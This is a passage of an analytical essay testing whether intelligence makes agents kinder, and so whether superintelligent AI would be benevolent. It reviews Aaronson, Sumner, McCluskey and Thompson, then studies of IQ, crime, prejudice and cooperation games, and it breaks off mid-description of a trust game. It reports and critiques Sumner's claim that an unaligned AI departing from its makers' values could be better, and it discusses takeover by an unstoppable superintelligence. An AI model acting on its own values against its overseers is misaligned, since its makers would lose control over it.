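Aaronson anticipates the objection that Germany had some of the best universities in the world when it turned to Nazism. This is a much larger version of Bostrom's objection to Yudkowsky about wicked geniuses. Aaronson calls the Second World War a "civilization-scale test of the Orthogonality Thesis" and says its result is perhaps his best reason for optimism. The Nazis with PhDs and professorships, he writes, were mostly mediocrities who resented first-rate colleagues such as the physicist Max Planck and the mathematician David Hilbert, both of whom despised Hitler's ideology. He allows a couple of exceptions, the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan. He argues that the Allies had the great scientists and the philosophers who wrote clearly, and that they won partly because such people were drawn to the more moral side.

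Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark are hard to reconcile with the claim about mediocrities, because both had won the Nobel Prize in physics, Lenard in 1905 and Stark in 1919. Both publicly backed Hitler in 1924, nine years before he took power, and both later campaigned against what they called Jewish physics, by which they meant chiefly Einstein's. They do fit Aaronson's description of resentful men, and by the 1930s the newer physics had left them behind.

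Education did not keep people from taking part in the Holocaust either. On 20 January 1942, fifteen senior German officials met for less than two hours at Wannsee, in Berlin, to discuss the deportation and murder of Europe's Jews. According to *The Participants*, a book about these men, ten had been to university, eight had studied law and eight held doctorates, although a doctorate was considerably easier to get in the 1920s than it is now.

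The Wannsee figures are weak evidence about what education does to people. Governments recruit their senior officials from universities, so a meeting of senior officials will be full of graduates whatever its purpose. To learn whether education made Germans more or less likely to support Hitler, we would have to compare support among educated people with support among everybody else.

Doctors and students allow a rough comparison of this kind. Doctors joined the Nazi party at a much higher rate than the general population. Many had selfish reasons, since membership helped a career after 1933 and the removal of Jewish doctors left posts and patients for others. Careerism explains less about the students, because the Nazi students' league took control of the national student union in 1931, when Hitler was still in opposition and could offer its members very little. So in at least one country,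 at a crucial time, some of the best-educated groups supported Nazism more than the general public did.

Aaronson's list of fifteen Allied scientists raises a different problem. Eight, including Richard Feynman, Claude Shannon and Alan Turing, were born in the United States or Britain and worked for their own side in the war. The other seven came from continental Europe, and all had reason to fear the Nazis' racial policies. Leo Szilard, John von Neumann, Lise Meitner and Stanislaw Ulam came from Jewish families, as did the mothers of Niels Bohr and Hans Bethe and the wife of Enrico Fermi.

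These people may well have had excellent moral reasons for opposing Hitler, but where they ended up doesn't prove it. From April 1933 the German government dismissed Jewish academics by law, and Bethe lost his post that year. Meitner stayed at her institute in Berlin until 1938, when Germany annexed Austria and her Austrian passport no longer protected her. (Aaronson lists her among the people who built weapons and broke codes, but she refused to work on the atomic bomb.) Fermi had joined Mussolini's Fascist party in 1929, and he left Italy in 1938 after it passed racial laws. Because the list includes scientists whom the Nazis and their allies threatened or drove away, it can't show which side brilliant people choose when both sides would accept them.

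Brilliant Germans whom the regime would gladly have kept make a fairer test, and they made different choices. Erwin Schrödinger, who wasn't Jewish, gave up his chair in Berlin in 1933 because he disliked the new government. Max von Laue stayed and defended Einstein's theory in public. Heisenberg also stayed, and worked on the German uranium project. Jordan joined the Nazi Party. These are too few cases to estimate how often brilliant scientists supported or opposed the regime. Aaronson's impression that the very best tended to find Nazism contemptible may be right, but contempt often didn't lead to resistance, and most non-Jewish scientists kept their jobs.

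The claim about the outcome of the war also has problems. A commenter called Noah pointed out that the Soviet Union did by far the most fighting against Germany, and Stalin had been purging intellectuals for years. Another commenter, TGGP, thought the Axis lost because it was the smaller side, and noted that Germany had lost in much the same way in 1918, before the Nazis existed. The physicists on Aaronson's list who built the atomic bomb didn't defeat Hitler with it, because Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. The codebreakers more plausibly shortened the war.

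Even if brilliant scientists had decided the war, cause and effect would run the wrong way for the argument. Aaronson says that the Allies were more moral and *therefore* attracted cleverer people. A tolerant country would gain from this even if cleverness made no one kinder, because clever people, like everyone else, prefer to live where they are safe from their government. That would show that decency helps a society to win, but it gives no reason to expect decency from a machine that is already clever.

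Nazi Germany rules out the claim that learning always makes a society kinder, but not a long upward trend with terrible interruptions. How reassuring that trend is about AI depends on whether anyone can end the interruptions. Other countries ended the Nazi regime by force, but if a superintelligence turned out to be an exception to the trend, there might be nobody able to stop it.

### An AI better than its makers

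In 2025 Scott Sumner, an economist best known for a blog on monetary policy, argued from trends like these in a conversation with Nate Soares at LessOnline, a gathering of bloggers and their readers. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Sumner sees a pattern in which more intelligent agents are more ethical, and he is cautiously optimistic that it will continue when AIs become more intelligent than we are. Liron Shapira (2025), who campaigns for a pause in AI development, also interviewed him at LessOnline for the podcast Doom Debates, in an episode titled *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* Part of the interview covers the Nazis as an outlier in history.

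Peter McCluskey summarised the interview on his blog, Bayesian Investor. According to him, Sumner follows the philosopher Richard Rorty, who rejected the usual kind of moral realism, which holds that moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks. As McCluskey understands it, Sumner believes moral claims can be true, but that their truth depends on a society and its history.

This makes Sumner's position quite unlike that of the young Yudkowsky, who expected every Power to discover the same ethics. If moral truth depends on history, a mind with a different history has no obvious reason to arrive at our ethics. Sumner would have to say that AIs will belong to our history, perhaps because they learn from what we have written, in which case our writing matters at least as much as their intelligence.

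Sumner claims that an unaligned AI is likely to have better ethics than an aligned one. If Nazis had built a superintelligence and given it their values, it would have been monstrous. Sumner thinks it would have felt more empathy for Jews if they had tried to give it their values and failed. Our own culture is probably making moral mistakes too, and a wiser AI might correct them.

Perfect obedience to bad people is surely bad, and a failure of obedience could be an improvement. But an AI's values can differ from its makers' in any direction. An AI that ended up wanting paperclips would have no special hatred of Jews, but it would harm everybody in Germany alike. The claim is reassuring only if something pulls a misaligned AI towards better values than its makers had. Without that pull, people with decent values have far more to lose from misalignment than they can hope to gain.

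McCluskey thinks the claim is partly right but probably depends on contradictions in the Nazis' own moral system. The Nazis praised soldiers who had risked their lives for Germany, and thousands of German Jews had won medals in the First World War. An AI that took the principle about soldiers seriously might notice that the persecution violated it. This relies on a principle the Nazis already held, so a more intelligent mind would find nothing to correct in a moral system that was cruel but consistent.

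McCluskey also discusses psychopaths, whom Sumner expects to be incapable of empathy because something is missing from their cognition. McCluskey thinks experts disagree, though his evidence is an answer from the AI search engine Perplexity.

McCluskey acknowledges that Sumner mainly argues against people who are very confident of doom, and he accepts that uncertainty about moral trends should probably bring sensible people's estimates of doom below 90 percent. But he says that getting to 50 percent or lower requires looking at the goals that developers are likely to train AIs to follow.

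### Cooperation without us

McCluskey's earlier post, *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025), contains the most useful reply to Sumner. It splits Sumner's optimism into two claims. The first is that cooperative entities will come to dominate the world, partly because their ethical system is at least as advanced as ours. The second is that their cooperation will include humans.

McCluskey gives the claim about cooperation a probability of more than 90 percent. The trends that economists study support it, and he suggests that one could extend them back to the single cells that joined to form the first animals and plants. He doesn't think Soares meant to deny the claim. But this kind of cooperation is compatible with our extinction, just as the cells of a fox cooperate with one another and the fox still eats rabbits.

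Whether we would be included is a question about the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person or society takes into account. Many people believe that this circle has grown over the centuries, from the tribe to the nation and then to humanity, and McCluskey agrees that it has moved in the direction we now approve of. Economists can measure cooperation by its results, such as income and life expectancy, but we judge changes in the moral circle by our current moral standards. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* points out that the trend would look about as good by those standards if we had only been following fads.

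If moral opinion had wandered at random for three hundred years, people at the end would still see progress, because the changes would have led, on the whole, to their own beliefs. So our sense of moral progress can't by itself show that we were approaching a moral truth that a superintelligence would also approach. We can still call the abolition of slavery progress, but the justification has to be reasons such as the suffering of the slaves, rather than the direction in which opinion moved.

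McCluskey also thinks that people widened their moral circle largely after weighing practical benefits and drawbacks, with only a modest influence from altruism that was becoming more principled. He takes our treatment of chickens and cats to suggest that greater intelligence hasn't made people more ethical towards animals, though greater wealth has helped a little. The trend seems to him to have reversed for children, whose parents have increasingly restricted their freedom to wander during his lifetime, putting safety ahead of happiness almost as though they were keeping zoo animals. He finds it easy to imagine an AI treating us with the same kind of benevolence, which few of us would choose.

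In the post about the Doom Debates interview, McCluskey suggests that showing off is another motive for kindness. We sometimes protect animals to signal to other humans that we are generally cooperative, and these signals matter more now that we have left small towns and deal more with strangers. Kindness to dogs is a better signal than kindness to octopuses, partly because dogs can show gratitude. McCluskey sees no obvious reason why superintelligences would want to signal to one another by looking after people. He thinks that whether they keep us in their moral circle depends on hard-to-predict factors, such as how burdensome it is for them to deal with us and whether they have relevant altruistic goals.

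A defender of Sumner could reply that a very rich civilisation of machines would give up only a tiny share of its wealth by being kind to us, so even very mild goodwill might lead it to spare us a planet. That is a reasonable hope, but it depends on the machines having some goodwill towards us, which the trend towards cooperation doesn't supply.

### Gifted children and virtuous machines

Alan D. Thompson makes the boldest recent version of the argument in *Solace* (2025), where he extrapolates from exceptionally gifted children to superintelligence. Thompson, who advised the families of child prodigies for years before he turned to AI, cites psychologists who described such children as unusually truthful, compassionate and concerned about justice. He concludes that "the smarter someone is, the kinder they tend to be."

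Thompson's central comparison uses the Defining Issues Test, which measures how people reason about moral dilemmas. The psychologist Miraca Gross gave it to gifted children, and Microsoft researchers later gave it to language models. Two of those children scored 50 and 48, university students averaged 44.1, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 55.68. But the test measures only moral competence, and Thompson's own figures are a reason for caution. He says that an older model, GPT-3, did no better than chance, yet its score of 29.84 is slightly above the average he gives for high-school pupils, 28.7. It is hard to believe that random answers show as much moral development as a typical teenager has.

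Thompson discusses one exception, Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, whose IQ he gives as 167. He blames a week that Kaczynski spent isolated in hospital as a baby, and argues that AI should be safe from such damage because language models don't suffer as humans do. But if one week in infancy can outweigh an IQ of 167, kindness depends heavily on childhood, which language models don't have.

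Other people make Thompson's inference without any theory about gifted children. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports nine studies, with 3,895 participants in total, in which people inferred from a machine's intelligence that it had both moral competence and moral motivation. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked out a pattern after the fact. The studies don't show whether this inference is correct, but they do give a reason to discount the argument's intuitive appeal, since people seem inclined to believe the conclusion before they have heard any evidence.

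Some optimists about AI don't use the inference. On another episode of Doom Debates, Shapira spoke to a guest called Lumpenspace, who welcomes the prospect of AI superseding humanity. Shapira suggested that he must think the arc of intelligence bends towards morality, and Lumpenspace repeatedly said no.

An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues for eventually handing decisions over to machines. One reason it gives is that it expects AIs to be "more virtuous than people", and another is that it expects them to be much smarter. It also argues that developers should make sure AIs consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities because of them. On this view, greater intelligence alone doesn't make machines open to moral argument, so developers have to build that openness in.

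## Surveys and cohort studies: are cleverer or better educated people kinder?

Hall asserted that criminality has a strong negative correlation with IQ, but he gave no figures. Good figures exist for Sweden, where conscription was compulsory until 2007 and nearly all young men took an intelligence test at about 18. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, matched the scores of 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975 with their criminal records up to 2009. They counted convictions for violent offences such as assault, robbery, unlawful threats and homicide, but left out sexual offences, which may have different causes.

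### Violent crime

Men with a violent conviction scored lower, by 0.58 to 0.72 standard deviations depending on the groups compared. At the larger gap, a randomly chosen convicted man would score lower than a randomly chosen unconvicted man about seven times in ten.

Among men with full brothers, the researchers' model implies that about 11 percent of those one standard deviation below average in ability had a violent conviction, compared with 5 to 6 percent of men of average ability and 2 to 3 percent of those one standard deviation above average. The rate kept falling to the top of the ability scale.

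So Hall was right about the direction. But a boy who does well on tests is also more likely to have capable parents, live on a quiet street and have enough money at home, and any of these might keep him out of court. Researchers usually address this by comparing men from similar homes. When Frisell and colleagues adjusted for family income, single motherhood and the size of the town, the association barely changed, from −0.19 to −0.18 for each point on the test's nine-point scale.

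*Assessing Patterns of Anti-Social and Risky Behaviour in the Millennium Cohort Study* reports that the first meta-analysis of social class and crime, which pooled 35 studies in 1978, found an average effect of only −0.09. A factor so weakly linked to crime can't explain much of a stronger link between crime and something else. But the income a household declares for tax is a crude measure of what it is like to grow up there. It doesn't show, for example, whether anyone hit the children.

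Frisell and colleagues therefore compared brothers, who share most of the background that a census doesn't record. Two earlier studies had done this and found no significant link within families, but one had 105 delinquents and the other 411 twins, so they may have been too small to detect it. The Swedish study had 119,195 pairs of full brothers, and within these pairs the association weakened to −0.10.

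Part of that fall is due to errors in the test. Brothers tend to have similar scores, so a few points of chance error make up a larger share of the difference between them than of the difference between strangers. The researchers calculated that if the test was as reliable as it probably was, such errors alone would shrink the figure to between −0.14 and −0.17. Going by those numbers, family background accounts for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the association, and the rest comes from something about the men themselves.

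That something could be intelligence or a trait that goes with it, such as impulsivity, which the researchers mention. Brothers probably resemble each other in impulsivity about as much as in intelligence, and if so, comparing them can't show which trait is responsible. This matters for the argument about AI because a man who throws a punch on impulse may care about other people as much as his calmer brother does. Better self-control would then improve his conduct without improving his motives.

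Convictions also leave out offenders who were never caught or convicted. Frisell and colleagues think it likely that part of the association arises because less able offenders are easier to identify and do worse under interrogation and in court. If so, some clever violent offenders appear in the data as nonviolent. This makes it harder to extrapolate to a superintelligence, because one of the main worries is that it would be very good at not getting caught.

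### An extra year at school

Aaronson's version of the argument is about education rather than test scores. *The Association Between Academic Achievement and Subsequent Youth Offending*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that pupils who do worse at school are more likely to offend later. The link is weak but seems to persist after adjustment for factors such as earlier offending.

Changes in school-leaving laws give better evidence about cause. When a government raises the leaving age, some teenagers stay in school who would otherwise have left. They differ from those who left a year or two earlier mainly in their date of birth, so if they commit fewer crimes, the extra schooling is probably the reason. Economists who have made such comparisons have generally found that more schooling reduces crime.

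This supports Aaronson's case, but it doesn't show that school changed what the pupils cared about. A boy can't steal cars while he is in class, and later he may get a better job and have more to lose by stealing one. He might also have learned to think about the owner, but the crime figures would look much the same if he hadn't. And because these studies vary schooling but not natural ability, we can learn little from them about what would happen if somebody became more intelligent.

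### Prejudice, and what a correlation of 0.2 means

Most people never commit a violent crime, so researchers have also asked how people regard those who are unlike them. *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (2008) used data on 7,070 people born in Britain in 1970, who took intelligence tests at ten and answered questions about their attitudes at thirty. Those with higher scores were more opposed to racism, more favourable to working women, more socially liberal and more trusting of democracy. Their educational qualifications explained part of the association, but their occupational class explained none.

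*Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes* (2012) used two British samples totalling 15,874 people. People with lower intelligence in childhood tended to be more racist as adults, largely because they tended to hold more conservative views, which were associated with racism.

In the study of people born in 1970, the tests came twenty years before the questions about attitudes, so racism can't have lowered the scores. But parents who fill a house with books may also teach their children not to look down on foreigners, in which case the scores and the attitudes would have a common cause.

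*The Association of Cognitive Ability with Right-wing Ideological Attitudes and Prejudice* (Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2015) pooled 23 studies with 27,011 participants and found a correlation of −0.19 between cognitive ability and prejudice. The correlation did not differ significantly between the kinds of ability tested. It was strongest for ethnocentrism, prejudice against other ethnic groups in general.

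Onraet and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.20 between ability and right-wing attitudes, such as respect for tradition and authority. This isn't evidence about kindness, because people with traditional views can be very kind. Even if left-wing views were a sign of kindness, the correlation wouldn't help much, because brighter children in two British cohorts of more than 7,100 people each grew up to be more conservative about economics (Lewis and Bates, *Higher levels of childhood intelligence predict increased support for economic conservatism*).

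Suppose that kindness in general correlates with ability at 0.2, about as strongly as freedom from prejudice does, rather than at the 0.34 in the example of a 70-degree angle. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one trait that the other accounts for, so ability would account for 4 percent of the variation in kindness. If you met two strangers and guessed that the more intelligent one was also the kinder, you would be right about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if you tossed a coin.

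About one person in 32,000 is four standard deviations above average in ability. If both traits follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.2, people at that level should be, on average, 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in kindness. But they would still differ a lot from one another, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.04), or 0.98, around their group's average. To be less kind than the average person, one of them would have to fall more than 0.8/0.98 = 0.82 of these standard deviations below the group's average, and about 21 percent would.

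A defender of the argument could fairly object that questionnaires are inaccurate, which makes correlations look smaller than they are. If the ability test has a reliability of 0.8 and the kindness measure 0.7, the true correlation would be about 0.27. The share of people in the group who are less kind than average would then fall to about 13 percent.

### Equality in principle and in practice

The calculation assumes that people who report less prejudice are kinder. Wodtke, in *Are Smart People Less Racist*, gives reasons for doubt. He used the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, and analysed answers from 21,695 white people between 1972 and 2010. All of them had taken a ten-question verbal test, and he divided them into thirds by their scores. These are some of the percentages who agreed with each view:

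| View | Lowest third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people are lazy | 45.7 | 38.8 | 28.8 |
| Black and white children should attend the same schools | 81.6 | 91.2 | 95.8 |
| The authorities should bus pupils between districts to integrate schools | 27.0 | 20.1 | 22.4 |
| Employers should give black applicants preference | 15.2 | 8.2 | 13.1 |

Answers to the first two questions improve steadily with verbal ability. Nearly everyone in the top third favoured integrated schools, but fewer than a quarter supported busing, the main practical way to integrate them. When Wodtke adjusted for education, family background and other factors, whites with higher verbal ability were less likely than other whites to support busing and job preferences, and generally no more likely to support other remedies.

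Wodtke tests two rival theories. On what he calls the enlightenment view, intelligent people see through stereotypes and become sincerely committed to equality. On the ideological refinement view, intelligent members of a dominant group are better at protecting its advantages. They notice that crude insults provoke resistance, so they endorse equality in general terms but find respectable objections to anything that would bring it about.

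The answers about policy fit the second theory better but don't prove it. A parent might oppose busing because it put small children on a bus for an hour a day. Wodtke's questions about two of the other policies, tax incentives and spending on black schools, went to only 400 people, which is too few to rule out a modest effect. In the raw figures for school spending, 77.5 percent of the top third were in favour, compared with 59.3 percent of the lowest third.

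Two other findings are harder to explain away. When Wodtke looked at the full range of answers to questions about black people instead of a simple yes or no, low scorers were more likely to give extreme answers in both directions, while high scorers tended to choose the neutral option, which looks more like caution than goodwill. He also found that the link between verbal ability and tolerance was much weaker, and in some cases absent, among whites born well before the civil rights movement.

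If intelligence made people see that racism is wrong, it should have done so for people born in 1910 too. An optimist can answer that people born then had rarely heard the case against racism, and that intelligent people were the quickest to accept it once they heard it. But intelligent people may also be quick to pick up whatever opinions their society rewards, which could help explain why German students took to Nazism before most of their neighbours.

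Opinions can also differ from conduct, as Schwitzgebel and Rust found among ethics professors. Even Wodtke's respondents, who only had to answer questions, supported equality less when asked what somebody should do about it.

### Whom clever people dislike

Most studies of prejudice measure attitudes towards ethnic minorities, gay people and other groups that have often suffered from it. Brandt and Crawford (2016), in *Answering unresolved questions about the relationship between cognitive ability and prejudice*, included other groups as well, using a representative sample of 5,914 Americans. According to Stewart-Williams, in *Intelligence and Prejudice*, participants took a ten-word vocabulary test and rated their feelings towards various groups from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Brandt and Crawford counted any negative feeling towards a group as prejudice, whether or not it was justified.

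They found that, as usual, participants with lower scores were colder towards groups seen as liberal or unconventional, or whose members had little choice about belonging, such as ethnic groups. But participants with higher scores were colder towards groups seen as conservative or conventional, or whose members chose to join. Overall, people with high and low scores were about equally biased, but against different groups.

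A reader of Stewart-Williams's article objected that disliking a group for its beliefs isn't the same as disliking it for its skin colour. If you think Christian fundamentalism does harm, a cold rating of fundamentalists may just express that opinion. It seems right that racial prejudice is worse, because nobody can stop belonging to a race. To that extent the more able participants' prejudices are less bad, and the claim that everyone is equally prejudiced is misleading. But people have killed one another over religion for centuries, even though the victims could in principle have converted.

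Cassario, Vallabha and colleagues (2024), again including Brandt, looked more closely at politics in *Cognitive ability, but not cognitive reflection, predicts expressing greater political animosity*, using two national surveys from 2012 and 2016 that covered 9,035 Americans. In both years, people with higher and lower ability scores differed by almost nothing in their average warmth towards the twenty or so groups in the survey. If ability made people more tolerant in general, higher scorers should have been warmer.

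People's feelings towards groups generally depended more on politics among those with higher ability scores. In 2012, liberals with lower scores were about 12 points colder on the 100-point scale towards the most conservative groups imaginable than towards the most liberal ones, while the gap among liberals with higher scores was 38 points. In 2016 the gaps were 30 and 51 points. The pattern was weaker among conservatives, whose gaps in 2012 were 34 and 44 points in the opposite direction. In 2016 their gap did not vary with ability.

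The researchers' explanation is that more able people know more about politics, so they are better at working out which groups are on their side. On this account, ability helps people act on loyalties they already have, much as a selfish player in the prisoner's dilemma defects more reliably as she understands the game better. The study can't prove this, because it measured people only once and used a vocabulary test, which is a rough guide to intelligence. A further study of 3,498 people looked at the habit of checking one's first impressions, rather than at ability, and found no link with political hostility in either direction.

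In *Studying a Heterogeneous Array of Target Groups Can Help Us Understand Prejudice* (2019), Brandt and Crawford review traits that predict prejudice against nearly every kind of group. One is being low in Agreeableness, a broad personality trait that includes warmth and consideration for others. Disagreeable people were colder towards groups of high and low status alike, though not towards robots or frogs. Cognitive ability is not one of these traits, because higher ability predicts more prejudice against some kinds of group and less against others.

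Aaronson said that, in his experience, kindliness has nothing to do with intelligence. Agreeableness is also much closer to what he had in mind than freedom from racial prejudice is.

### Kindness and keeping out of trouble

The Swedish court records and the American surveys can't distinguish benevolence from indifference, because they measure the absence of bad conduct or bad opinions. A man who has no criminal convictions, never says anything offensive and votes for school integration may be generous and loving, or he may be indifferent to other people and have no reason to hurt them.

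Psychopathy is more closely related to benevolence, since a lack of concern for others is one of its main features. In *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders*, researchers rated offenders on four aspects of psychopathy. Only the affective aspect, which covers callousness and lack of remorse, correlated with intelligence. The correlation was weak and negative, so more intelligent offenders tended to be slightly less callous.

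This gives the argument a little support, perhaps slightly more than it seems to. An intelligent man usually needs some other strong reason to end up in prison for violence, and callousness is an obvious one. We might therefore expect more intelligent prisoners to be more callous, even if the two traits were unrelated in the rest of the population, but the researchers found the reverse. But one sample of young offenders can't establish how the traits are related in everyone else.

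Frisell and colleagues note that some clinical studies suggest higher intelligence may go with more violence among people with psychopathic personalities. If so, intelligence makes people safer only when they already have some concern for others, which would be a more worrying result for AI. The evidence isn't strong. In the study of young offenders, intelligence changed the relation between manipulativeness and aggression, but only very slightly.

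Generosity would be the best thing to measure, because a donor gives something up. Onraet and colleagues mention earlier research that found more altruism among people of higher ability. Records of charitable giving could be used to check this on a large scale, but they are hard to interpret because educated people earn more. If a lawyer on £60,000 gives £600 and a cleaner on £20,000 gives £300, the lawyer has given twice as much money, but the cleaner has given a larger share of her income and probably felt the loss more. Whether education goes with generosity can therefore depend on whether we count the amount given or the share of income. In the laboratory, researchers can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same sum to share.

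### Past the top of the scale

The argument works only if the relation between ability and kindness continues far above the human range, but these studies provide little evidence even about the top of that range. The Swedish test put men into nine bands, and the highest band contains roughly the top 4 percent, or about 28,000 of the 700,514 men. Only about 22 of them would be at least four standard deviations above average, and the data don't distinguish them from the rest of the band. The American surveys used a ten-word vocabulary test, which can't distinguish among people who knew all ten words.

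Crime rates are also a poor basis for extrapolation because they can't fall below zero. If between 2 and 3 percent of fairly able men have a violent conviction, that rate can fall by at most 2 or 3 percentage points, however intelligent people become. Once it reached zero, the data would look the same whether kindness kept rising or stopped.

If the straight line in the worked example did continue, then with a correlation of 0.2, a mind ten standard deviations above average in ability would on average be two standard deviations above average in kindness. That would make it kinder than about 43 people in 44. Most of us know somebody that kind, but such people usually have very little power, and we don't know how they would behave if they could do whatever they liked to everyone else.

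The meaning of "ten standard deviations" is also unclear. An intelligence test score only records a person's rank. Someone who scores 130 does better than about 98 percent of the population. But everyone who has ever lived would fall well below ten standard deviations, so a score that high no longer describes a position among people, and there is no agreed way to say how much more intelligent a machine with that score would be. Before extending the line that far, one would have to decide what the horizontal axis measures.

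## Experiments on ability, cooperation and giving

Experiments can test kindness more directly than court records or surveys allow, because the experimenter controls what a player could gain by being kind and whether the partner can respond. Much of the work on ability and cooperation uses the prisoner's dilemma, played either once or repeatedly with the same partner.

### When cooperation pays

The payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and your partner will cooperate until you defect once, then defect forever. You get 5 points in this round and 1 in every later round if you defect now, and 3 in every round if you keep cooperating.

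Whether cooperating or defecting is better depends on how much the later rounds count. Let *d* be the weight you give to the next round compared with this one, so the round after next has a weight of *d*², and so on. This weight can reflect your patience or the chance that there will be a next round. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − *d*), and defecting is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) gives 3 and 5 − 4*d*, so cooperating is at least as good when *d* is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5 or more. If *d* is 0.75, cooperating is worth 12 points and defecting 8. If *d* is 0.25, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting about 5.3.

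This calculation does not include the partner's welfare. A clever selfish player might see the benefit of cooperating sooner and stick to the plan better when 5 points are available, so we should expect abler people to cooperate more in long games even if ability has no effect on benevolence. If ability does make people care more about others, it should also matter when the game will probably end soon or when nobody can reply.

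### Groups that learn to cooperate

Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, combined 36 repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every 100 points on their university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had advised anyone who wants cooperation to encourage players to be patient and perceptive, and Jones suggests that more intelligent groups follow this advice without being given it.

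Jones's result survived several checks, but it comes from comparing whole universities, and those with high scores usually differ from others in wealth and much else. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, avoided this problem by sorting students within one university. Their experiments involved 792 students, almost none of whom had studied economics or game theory. The students took a test of abstract reasoning and came back two days later to play for money. In many sessions the researchers grouped high scorers with high scorers and low scorers with low scorers, without telling them. When they later asked roughly 100 students how they thought the groups had been formed, only one or two mentioned intelligence.

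Each student played a series of games, each with a new anonymous partner, and after every round there was a 75 percent chance of another round. The two kinds of group cooperated at similar rates at first, but over time the higher scorers came to cooperate 80 to 90 percent of the time and the lower scorers about 40 percent.

This large difference would support the argument if it reflected kindness. Proto and colleagues tested that by lowering the chance of another round to 50 percent. Cooperation was then low in both kinds of group, except in one session of higher scorers, where it rose. The researchers concluded that more intelligent people are not unconditional cooperators.

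The payoffs help to explain why. Each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. By the formula above, cooperating can be worthwhile whenever *d* is at least (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08, a condition both versions met. But the formula assumes that the partner starts by cooperating, which a student facing a stranger can't know.

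Suppose the stranger is either a constant defector or a conditional cooperator, someone who starts by cooperating and answers defection with defection. With a 50 percent chance of stopping after each round, a game lasts two rounds on average, so the first round counts for half. A conditional cooperator who meets a constant defector gets 12 points in the first round and 25 in each later round, an average of 18.5, while the defector averages 37.5. Compared with always defecting, conditional cooperation therefore earns 48 − 37.5 = 10.5 points a round more if the partner is also a conditional cooperator, and 25 − 18.5 = 6.5 points less if the partner always defects. It earns more on average only when the chance of meeting a conditional cooperator is above 6.5/17, or about 38 percent. With a 75 percent chance of another round, that threshold falls to about 16 percent.

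Proto and colleagues estimated which strategies the students were using in their last five games, and what each strategy would earn on average against the other members of the group:

| Chance of another round | Group | Share who always defected | Points per round from always defecting | Points per round from conditional cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | Higher scorers | 4 percent | 32.65 | 46.90 |
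| 75 percent | Lower scorers | 44 percent | 28.97 | 36.36 |
| 50 percent | Higher scorers | 60 percent | 29.97 | 30.24 |
| 50 percent | Lower scorers | 77 percent | 27.85 | 25.22 |

In the short games, about 40 percent of the higher scorers were conditional cooperators, almost exactly the share at which conditional cooperation and constant defection earn the same. Most of the lower scorers always defected, which earned them more than cooperating would have. Their mistake came in the long games, where 44 percent of them always defected even though cooperating would have earned them over 7 points more a round, so they had reason to cooperate out of self-interest alone.

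Much of the trouble in sustaining cooperation came from lapses. Psychologists call the failure to apply a rule that one knows and could state "goal neglect", and it is more common among people with lower test scores. In the long games, the lower scorers were more likely to defect right after a round in which both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points at once but put further cooperation at risk. These lapses were rare in both groups, but they added up because each one led a partner to expect defection. The higher scorers were, if anything, a little quicker to punish a defector.

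Ability mattered much less in two other games that the students played repeatedly. In the stag hunt, two players earn 48 each if both hunt the stag. A player who hunts a hare gets 25 whatever the partner does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. In the battle of the sexes, the players earn something only if they settle on the same plan, but each prefers a different plan. Higher scorers took turns more often in the battle of the sexes, but higher and lower scorers coordinated about equally often and earned about the same. In both games, a player gains nothing by breaking an agreement, so there is no temptation to resist. If intelligence increased cooperation by making people more considerate, it's hard to see why it would matter mainly where somebody had to give up a quick gain for a larger one later.

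At the end of the experiment, Proto and colleagues asked the students whether they had cooperated because it felt like the right thing to do or because it made them feel nice. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly, which supports the same conclusion.

### When one player knows she is cleverer

In other sessions, Proto and colleagues mixed students of all scores, which benefited the lower scorers. Groups made up only of lower scorers cooperated about 14 percentage points less than the mixed groups over the same number of games. Higher scorers in the mixed groups earned more at first, but the gap closed over time, so they don't seem to have used their advantage to exploit the others. That is mildly encouraging, although exploitation would probably not have earned them more, since a cheated partner could defect in the next round.

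The players in these sessions didn't know one another's scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues studied the effect of disclosing them. Disclosure reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because the more intelligent players trusted lower-scoring partners less. In a version of the battle of the sexes where the two plans paid nearly the same, the more intelligent players tried to impose the one they preferred.

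This matters for the argument about AI because a superintelligence would know it was playing against someone less able. The groups that cooperated best were made up of people about equally good at the game, who could count on each other to see what was at stake. A machine might regard us, perhaps correctly by its standards, as bad partners who forget agreements and defect for no reason.

### Truck drivers who never met again

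Testing for kindness rather than foresight requires a game in which the partner cannot respond. Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, ran one with 1,066 trainee truck drivers at an American company. The trainees make a useful change from university students, and the researchers could adjust for schooling, income and personality.

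Two anonymous trainees each started with $5. The first could send the second either all of it or nothing, and the researchers doubled whatever was sent. The second could then send back anything from $0 to $5, which the researchers also doubled. If both sent everything, each ended with $10. The pair played once, and every trainee made choices in both roles.

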